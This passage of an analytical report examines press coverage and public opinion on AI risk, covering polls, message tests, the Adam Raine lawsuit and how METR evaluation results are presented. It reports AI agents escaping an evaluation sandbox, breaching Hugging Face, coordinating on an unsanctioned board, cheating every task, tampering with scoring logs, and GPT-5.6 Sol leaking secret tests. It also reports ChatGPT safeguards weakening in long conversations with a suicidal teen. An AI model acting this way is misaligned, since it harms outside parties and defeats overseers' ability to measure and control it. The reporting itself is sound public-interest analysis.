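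When covering system failures, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable products with crude safeguards, while right-leaning ones tended to write about extinction and loss of control. This could matter to groups that campaign on existential risk, because it suggests that conservative readers had already encountered their argument. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers illustrate the contrast with examples and don't count them, and right-leaning outlets supplied under 6% of the American articles. Most of those came from a handful of opinion sites, including NewsBusters, which exists to accuse the media of liberal bias, so it is unsurprising that it found the same bias in chatbots.

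*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a wider study by the same researchers, measured coverage of existential risk directly. It used the same database and period but covered 27 countries, and extracted 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of those articles, followed by legal and rights-related risks (32.9%), cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI (14.2%), content safety (8.3%), existential risk (7.2%) and environmental harm (1.9%). The existential category includes loss of control and misaligned systems as well as human extinction. These percentages exclude articles that reported no harm. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles in the sample.

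This fits badly with Marsh's complaint that journalists gave too much attention to frontier catastrophes. Over the whole period, the press gave far more attention to jobs, fakes and discrimination. But Marsh was writing just after the British summit of November 2023, when coverage of catastrophes may have been unusually common, and an average over almost three years would hide a few weeks like that. Article counts also don't measure prominence, and one front-page warning of extinction may affect readers more than twenty short items about copyright.

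The 27-country study gives no share for system failures. Its classification system was more detailed than MIT's, and GPT-4o applied it less accurately, scoring 0.60 against human coders on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 in the six-country study. The researchers therefore reported only six categories, in each of which the model had found at least 70% of the cases that people had marked.

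The figure for existential risk may have a separate flaw. A prompt printed in the appendix to the six-country study defines "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because somebody copied the definition of another category. The list of categories in that prompt closely resembles the one in the 27-country study. If the researchers used the same prompt there, the model may have relied on the category's name rather than its definition, since its labels still matched those of the human coders reasonably well.

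Both studies cover only articles in English, and the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected for one study and 26.2% for the other, partly because of paywalls. If subscription publications employ more specialist technology reporters, the studies probably undercount technical stories. The two samples also come from the same source and period, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The data stop in October 2024, before several of the events that have since shaped public discussion. For example, human-computer interaction, the least covered category in the table, includes emotional dependence on chatbots, which within a year was the subject of one of the best-known AI stories.

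Newer research has not yet filled this gap. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used articles only up to September 2024, from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The study used two language models to state the moral of each story. North American stories about AI were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a moral about caution, but North American news was also gloomier in general. About 33% of its AI stories were negative, compared with 41% of a sample of its other stories. Adjusting for the tone of each article reduced the difference in caution to 5 points.

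Adjusting for tone may overcorrect. A story that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning, so the adjustment removes some of the caution the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison with other news is more convincing, and it gives campaigners reason to hesitate before treating alarming headlines as a sign that American journalists are especially worried about AI.

### Focusing events and the attention cycle

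Three-year averages can't show what happens in the week after something goes badly wrong. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or failure that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), and found that similar disasters could have very different political effects. Much depended on whether an organised group was ready to say what the event meant and what to do about it, and visible damage also helped. An oil spill produces photographs of dead birds, but the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant left little to photograph, and the industry could argue that its safety systems had worked.

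Public attention to a problem usually fades. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes an issue-attention cycle with five stages. Experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Interest declines, and the issue enters a long period of only occasional attention. Agencies and programmes founded during the alarm often outlast it.

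Downs expected this pattern when a problem hurts a minority, arises from something that benefits many people, and soon stops being exciting. Harm from chatbots meets the first two conditions, because most users aren't seriously harmed and find the product useful. They therefore have a reason to lose interest once a remedy becomes inconvenient.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. He had first used the chatbot for schoolwork. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their complaint alleged that ChatGPT had become Adam's closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and given him information about suicide methods. It also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet the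 conversations had continued. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in a court filing that November that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

The public learned about the death more than four months after it happened, so the lawsuit became the focusing event. It gave journalists a date, a company to question, parents willing to speak and long extracts from the conversations. The family's lawyers had also already attributed the death to a company rushing an unsafe product to market, which is much easier to report than an unexplained change in a model's behaviour.

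OpenAI gave the technical explanation in *Helping People When They Need It Most*, published on the day of the lawsuit. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. A chatbot produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far. At the start, its safety training strongly influences how it answers a message about self-harm. After hundreds of messages, the conversation itself may have more influence, and the model may continue in the tone and role already established. Testers who ask only a single alarming question would miss this problem, because the model could pass every time. To find it, they would have to imitate weeks of conversation with a distressed teenager.

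This fault did reach the public through Kashmir Hill's New York Times report on the case, which quoted OpenAI's admission about long conversations. But the admission was a small part of a story about a boy and his parents. The report did not answer harder questions, such as how quickly the safeguards weaken and whether other companies' chatbots have the same fault. A reporter could not have answered those questions from one family's records.

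Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and by the end of that month OpenAI had introduced parental controls. The controls responded to the story as most people understood it, as one about children. They don't help a lonely adult who has an equally long conversation with the same model. In Hilgartner and Bosk's terms, child safety had won the competition to define the problem, ahead of the reliability of safeguards in long conversations.

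### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Such an agent is a model that can use tools and carry out long tasks by itself. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

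Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the break-in started with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process data. Each weakness let the attackers run their own code on the company's machines. They then gained wider permissions and moved from one internal system to another. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

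OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can attack computer systems, with each agent in its own sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from everything else. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the trouble began in May, when agents found an unexpected way to communicate through Artifactory, software inside the company's systems. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to get out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face.

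On the same day, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research published their own account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three had worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a short summary that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation. They spent several more days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with its logs. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked.

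This is the same alignment failure as when the programming assistant tampers with its checks, but on a much larger scale. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, but the agents tried to get a high score. Better sandboxes would make such an episode less likely to hurt anyone outside the company, but they would not change whatever in the training led the agents to cheat. Nobody outside OpenAI could find out what that was in six days.

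METR has asked for independent investigators to have much deeper access after an incident like this. According to The Decoder, it wants them to be able to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They could also search the training data for similar incidents, or remove part of the data, retrain a model and see whether the behaviour disappears. The Raine family could give reporters the conversations from Adam's phone. Hugging Face had the traces of a break-in, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records. METR had to let OpenAI redact its report, although METR says it marks any redaction important to its conclusions.

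News reports kept the outline of the story but changed several details. The Axios headline of 21 July blamed "one of its models", though the article mentioned several, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that "thousands" of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, but the investigators had counted about 1,200 agents. Only some of those joined the attack, nearly 700 according to Agence France-Presse. A difference of a few hundred agents may not matter to most readers, but they could take "one model" to mean a single defective product, or "thousands of agents" to mean an army. An agent is a running copy of a model with tools, so a company can run one model as a thousand agents if it can pay for the computing power.

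Accounts of the agents' motive also changed. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. That was a reasonable reading of what the two companies had disclosed, but METR's investigation later pointed to the scorer instead. Fortune also wrote that "the AI didn't know it was hacking", which nobody had established. The investigators found at least one agent that called another's activity malicious and took no part.

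Such descriptions affect who gets the blame. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed newspaper articles and social media posts about AI from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed people who work in the field. They found a continuing argument over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a person, and that people struggle to decide who is responsible for its effects. Fortune's explanation made the agents sound innocent. The chief executive of Hugging Face said that OpenAI had no malicious intent, which left open whether the company had been careless. By late August, coverage had turned to that carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

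A company that ignored warnings is easy to blame, and that description seems fair in this case. But blaming the company makes an unsolved research problem look like a management failure, which readers could reasonably expect better managers to fix. Axios deserves some credit for its September article, published seven weeks after the attack, which reported researchers' view that stronger security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is the point technical specialists would most want the public to hear.

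### How much attention the incidents got, and for how long

Search data give a rough idea of how the public responded to the earlier case. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compares Google searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when the press reported the deaths of a Belgian man, fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine respectively. The last rise was large and sudden, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then, rose with it.

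Warnings about extinction had much less effect. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk, but the peak was low. The British summit that November barely increased searches. They rose again slightly and briefly in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues think was a side effect of the interest in Adam's death.

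The pattern agrees with the same researchers' message test, in which appeals about jobs and children did best. But two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the paper argues for this kind of campaign. The results also depend on the choice of search terms. People worried about extinction may type "superintelligence" or "will AI kill us", while someone who has just read about a teenager's death has an obvious phrase to look up. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that searches are volatile and don't reliably predict lasting mobilisation. Their data end in September 2025, weeks after the lawsuit, so they cover the alarm stage of Downs's cycle but not any later decline.

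The researchers polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, before the lawsuit, and tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October, after it. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show what Adam's story changed. The researchers recommend looking at donations and membership of campaign groups instead. These would be better evidence than searches, since joining a group takes more effort than looking something up out of curiosity.

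Even membership figures would be hard to interpret after the attack on Hugging Face, because so much else happened soon afterwards. The reports of 26 August put the incident back in the news six weeks after it ended. In September, Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had begun an investigation. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill all humans. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested, which made his resignation an easy story for newspapers to cover. If PauseAI's sign-ups rose that month, the new members could have been responding to Coxon, to the attack or to warnings from chief executives.

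By early October 2026, less than three months had passed since the attack, and new disclosures had repeatedly put it back in the news, so it was too soon to say whether interest would fade as Downs predicted. Pollsters could find out by asking the same people every few months to rank AI against other national problems.

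## What the public worries about and which messages move it

In late September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two weeks later, the polling centre AP-NORC asked Americans which issues mattered to their vote in the November midterms. Only 35% counted AI among the most important, compared with 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The samples were similar in size, at 1,202 and 1,119 adults, so most of the difference probably comes from the question. It seems fairly typical to be very concerned about AI but rank several other issues above it.

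In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, just behind gun policy, with 44% calling it very important. The share was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republicans. Voters could call any number of issues very important, and 84% said the economy was. At least 28% must therefore have called both AI and the economy very important, and many of those voters probably had prices in mind when they voted.

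The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey (Trippenbach et al.) had already found a similar gap in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on human relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their children might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

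Concern about AI has been growing, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 felt more concern than excitement about AI's growing role in everyday life. In 2021 the share was 37%. Quinnipiac found a steeper rise, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). In March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. These figures don't show whether AI has moved up people's list of problems. Comparing Seismic's rankings with the American pollsters' wouldn't show this either, because Seismic asked about problems in general and the pollsters asked about votes, so any difference could come from the questions rather than a change of opinion.

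Data centres were one part of AI that did become an election issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Opposition to having one nearby had grown from 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll to 72% in September. In March, people mainly objected to the effect on electricity costs, water use and noise, which are unrelated to whether AI models behave as intended. Because each data centre has a specific location and owner, neighbours can oppose it at a planning meeting. But voters who thought AI did more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres, so some of them may have been objecting to AI itself.

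Some of the worry may not be about AI in particular. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average in Seismic's survey, and 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. In late September 2026, 73% of American adults told AP-NORC Center (2026) that the country was heading in the wrong direction, and people who feel that way might be pessimistic about almost anything they are asked about. Pollsters could check this by asking the same people about another new technology, such as gene editing.

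### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have asked about the worst outcomes in several ways, and the table compares Quinnipiac's result with three others. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an Ipsos poll commissioned by ABC News and the Washington Post. etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) covers a German poll by Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) covers a Russian poll by Naked Science and Russian Field.

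| Country, date and sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults (Quinnipiac) | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Russia, 3–6 November 2026, 1,800 adults (Russian Field) | Fears that AI may escape human control are definitely or mostly justified | 59% |
| Germany, reported in November 2026, 1,006 people aged 16 and over (Bitkom) | They fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | 49% |
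| United States, October 2026, a national panel (Ipsos) | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

The two American results are 40 points apart, although the polls took place within weeks of each other. The results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be concerned about it without calling the risk high. In a third poll, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September, about two thirds saw a moderate risk. A campaign group could accurately quote the highest of these numbers, and an AI company the lowest.

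More people saw a high risk in each of the other dangers Ipsos asked about than in extinction: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people becoming unable to make decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality. Hacking is also one of the abilities that technical evaluators test most closely, but respondents may have been thinking of criminals who use AI rather than agents that break out of a test by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which surveyed 2,051 American adults in mid-September, found that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own, and even more people worried about humans using the models to harm others.

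The age pattern varies too. In Germany, 61% of people aged 65 and over feared that AI could wipe out humanity, compared with 34% of those under 30, and older Russians were also more worried about losing control. In the United States, young people were more negative about AI, with 65% of adults under 30 telling Ipsos that it was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. This could be a national difference, but the American question was broader, and young Americans may have been thinking about jobs when they answered it. The share of young Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center.

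Support for safety measures is even higher than concern. In Germany, 92% wanted every AI system to have an emergency off-switch, although 56% thought AI was more of an opportunity than a risk. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Respondents could support either measure without giving anything up or explaining how to stop a system that has learned to avoid being switched off.

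### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained why people fear some dangers far out of proportion to the number of deaths they cause. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, including nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles, on qualities such as how new each one was and how well people could control it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced most of them to two dimensions.

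Slovic called one of these dimensions dread. A hazard scores high on it if people think it uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom it hurts. He called the other unknown risk, and it covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both and bicycles low on both. Dread was more closely related to people's overall judgement of risk. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts judged risk mostly by expected deaths per year. When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first and the experts put it twentieth.

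Slovic did not ask about AI, but a machine that nobody can control and that might kill everyone would score near the maximum on dread. AI is also new, and even its makers can't fully explain its internal computation. The theory therefore predicts widespread fear and widespread support for strict rules, which is roughly what the polls show. In a Chapman University survey of 1,221 American adults in April 2026, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. This fear ranked third in the survey, behind corrupt officials and American involvement in a new world war, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*.

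The evidence on unfamiliarity is less clear. In the same survey, 55% of people who never used AI had this fear, compared with 46% of those who used it at least weekly. Using AI may make people less afraid, but people who are afraid of it may also refuse to use it. Pew's figures show that American concern rose as chatbots became ordinary products, which suggests that familiarity is not very reassuring.

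Slovic's method was not designed to predict action, and his respondents judged hazards without having to give anything up. A high dread score shows how a danger looks to people when they are thinking about it, but they may seldom think about it, or may believe that nothing they do will help. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed research on frightening messages, mostly from health campaigns, and found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective about the danger. When people lacked that belief, strong fear appeals tended to make them defensive.

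AI campaigns often lack an obvious action for people to take. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Boston 25 News). He also brought up *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

### The test of eighteen messages

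Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages might get people past that point and make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 American adults online. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the best and the worst.

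This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. On an ordinary rating scale, a polite respondent can give every message eight out of ten, but here she has to choose. The survey involved 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings, or about 3,543 for each message. Suppose respondents chose an invented message about call-centre workers as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times. In the simplest version of the scoring, the message gets:

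(1,100 − 700) / 3,543 ≈ 0.11

Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to 1, for one always picked as best. If everyone picked at random, they would pick each message as best about 886 times and as worst about as often, so its score would be close to 0.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then, with a modest result, those about weapons of mass destruction. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. For jobs and children, stating a risk directly worked better than telling a story or saying that many people agreed.

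Responses differed somewhat between groups. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, those aged 25 to 34 to inequality, and Trump voters responded more than others to weapons of mass destruction. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

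Two of the four researchers work at Seismic, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, so all four belong to organisations with an interest in the answer. But they take extinction seriously and would presumably have been happy to learn that talking about it works, so their interest doesn't favour only one answer.

A more serious limitation is that the method only compares messages with each other. Each question produces exactly one best and one worst, so when messages are shown equally often, the 18 scores must average zero whether all of the messages persuade people or none do. Messages about jobs beat messages about extinction, but the test can't show whether either would get anybody to act, because every group saw messages and nobody had a real petition to sign.

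The jobs theme did best in the survey, but it could lead people to retrain rather than act politically. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one line: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero. The existential messages might also have done better with different wording, especially if they had mentioned something a person could do. But the existential theme did poorly in nearly every group, so a short message about extinction is probably a weak way to recruit the general public. Google searches support this, since they rose much more after reports of suicides than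 after warnings of extinction.

### Why extinction may be hard to campaign on

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations but admit that they borrowed these from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

One explanation is that people avoid thoughts of their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their existing view of the world, so they may reject the message that reminded them. The message test does not fit this well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which can also kill enormous numbers of people, did better than messages about inequality. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), 21 laboratories also repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and did not find the expected effect.

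People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. After three years it has doubled nine times and reached 512 hours, which is about three months of full-time work. Someone who expects it to grow by an hour every four months will predict ten hours. This could well explain why people find scenarios of very fast progress unbelievable, but not why people who already say they are concerned about human survival do nothing about it. The same mistake should also make people underestimate job losses, yet messages about jobs ranked first.

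The third explanation is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember and engage with information that relates to one's own life. Most people have had a job and been a teenager, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This explanation is the most convincing of the three, though polls suggest that people's worry is often not about themselves. While 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). In the Ipsos poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally.

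Seismic's survey contains a similar case. The foundation used statistical clustering to sort respondents into 20 groups, looking for people who were both worried about AI and likely to take part in politics. One group it recommends to campaigners, the "World Guardians", is older and richer than average, votes often and signs petitions. Its members don't think their own jobs are especially vulnerable, but they are nearly twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. The messages about jobs and children probably worked because people could easily picture the harm, whether or not they expected it to happen to them.

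If that is right, existential risk could become easier to campaign on as people see more examples of AI escaping control. Trippenbach and colleagues allow for this in their discussion of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both opinion and policy. They argue that the film worked because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it is a much weaker example than Hiroshima. But it happened nine months after the message test, and people might now respond differently to a message about losing control.

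### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument may have more effect than a single line. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

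The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. When many answers lie near the middle, a few changes can move the median up a whole range, in this case from 40–60% to 60–80%.

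Newcomers changed their minds most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their probability, and two lowered it. The experts had presumably heard most of Soares's arguments already.

This was an unusual audience. Its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' question did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are also likely to be interested in the speaker's views. There was no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about extinction for an hour, or from any wish to agree with the speaker. Surveying a second audience before and after a talk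 on something else would have made the study much stronger. Soares was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

Even so, the study counts against one claim by Trippenbach and colleagues, that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with existential risk. They cite the book's title as the kind of message that people dismiss, but some newcomers at Harvard engaged with the risk well enough to change their estimate of it. The study does not contradict the message test itself, because Kestin and Soares measured what people believed, while the message test compared what people said would make them act. Nobody asked the Harvard audience to do anything, and a person could leave the talk convinced that the danger was 70% and still not act.

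### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as Marsh object that messages about extinction draw attention away from present harms. If they are right, a campaign on existential risk could damage other causes even if it recruited nobody.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others read about present problems such as discrimination, and others read about AI's benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

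Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. In all three experiments, people worried much more about present harms to begin with. The experiments could have missed a small drop in that concern, but they would almost certainly have detected a large one. A sample of 10,800 people is enough for twelve groups of 900. If answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about a point, comparing two such groups will usually detect an average difference of 0.13 points.

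The Ipsos poll of October 2026 fits this finding. Company executives had spent much of September warning about AI that escapes control, yet nearly twice as many Americans saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. One poll can't show what respondents would have said without the warnings, so the experiments are better evidence.

People in the experiments read a few headlines and answered questions a few minutes later, so they could add a new worry without giving up an old one. Over several months, they might hear so much about superintelligence that they stop noticing reports about biased hiring software, which a short experiment wouldn't detect. A questionnaire also has room for every worry, so it doesn't reproduce the limited carrying capacity that Hilgartner and Bosk described. If a Senate committee gives its only hearing on AI before the summer to superintelligence,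 parents who wanted to testify about chatbots will have to wait until autumn, even if the senators are worried about both.

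## How evaluation results are presented to the public

Most people will never read an AI evaluation. They are more likely to come across a number, a story about something alarming a model did, a grade for a company, or news that a company has not published the safety tests it promised. These can be accurate, but they all leave out conditions that a specialist would want to know before drawing a conclusion.

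### One evaluation, three numbers

The best-known number in AI evaluation is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take skilled people between a few minutes and a day. Models tend to succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

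If people need time *t* for a task and the model's horizon is *h*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When the task length *t* equals the horizon *h*, the chance of success is one half for any β. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would fail half of two-hour tasks, so nobody could rely on it for work of that length.

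METR's chart of these horizons has become a symbol of fast progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls it "Exhibit A" for the exponential increase in AI capabilities. The unit is easy to misunderstand. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the hours are human working time, not how long a model can keep running. A model with an eleven-hour horizon might need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person eleven hours. The tasks also all involve software, so the horizon is little guide to how well a model would do a nurse's job.

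In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

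The model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating. The headlines in this table are invented, but an editor could have defended any of them.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | New OpenAI model trails Claude Mythos |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | AI can now do nearly two weeks' work |
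| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | AI can now do nearly seven weeks' work |

An invented example shows why the scoring matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks, and succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the testers discard those attempts. Discarding them leaves only five results, although it sounds like the fairest method. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

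METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR therefore based the conclusion that mattered most for policy mainly on evidence other than the famous number. It also warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

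The specialist press handled this well. Transformer's headline was about the cheating, as was The Decoder's, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and eWeek's was about the scoring rules. But a result that METR considers reliable can be harder to report carefully, because there is no obvious problem to write about. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and a headline would probably have room only for the best estimate.

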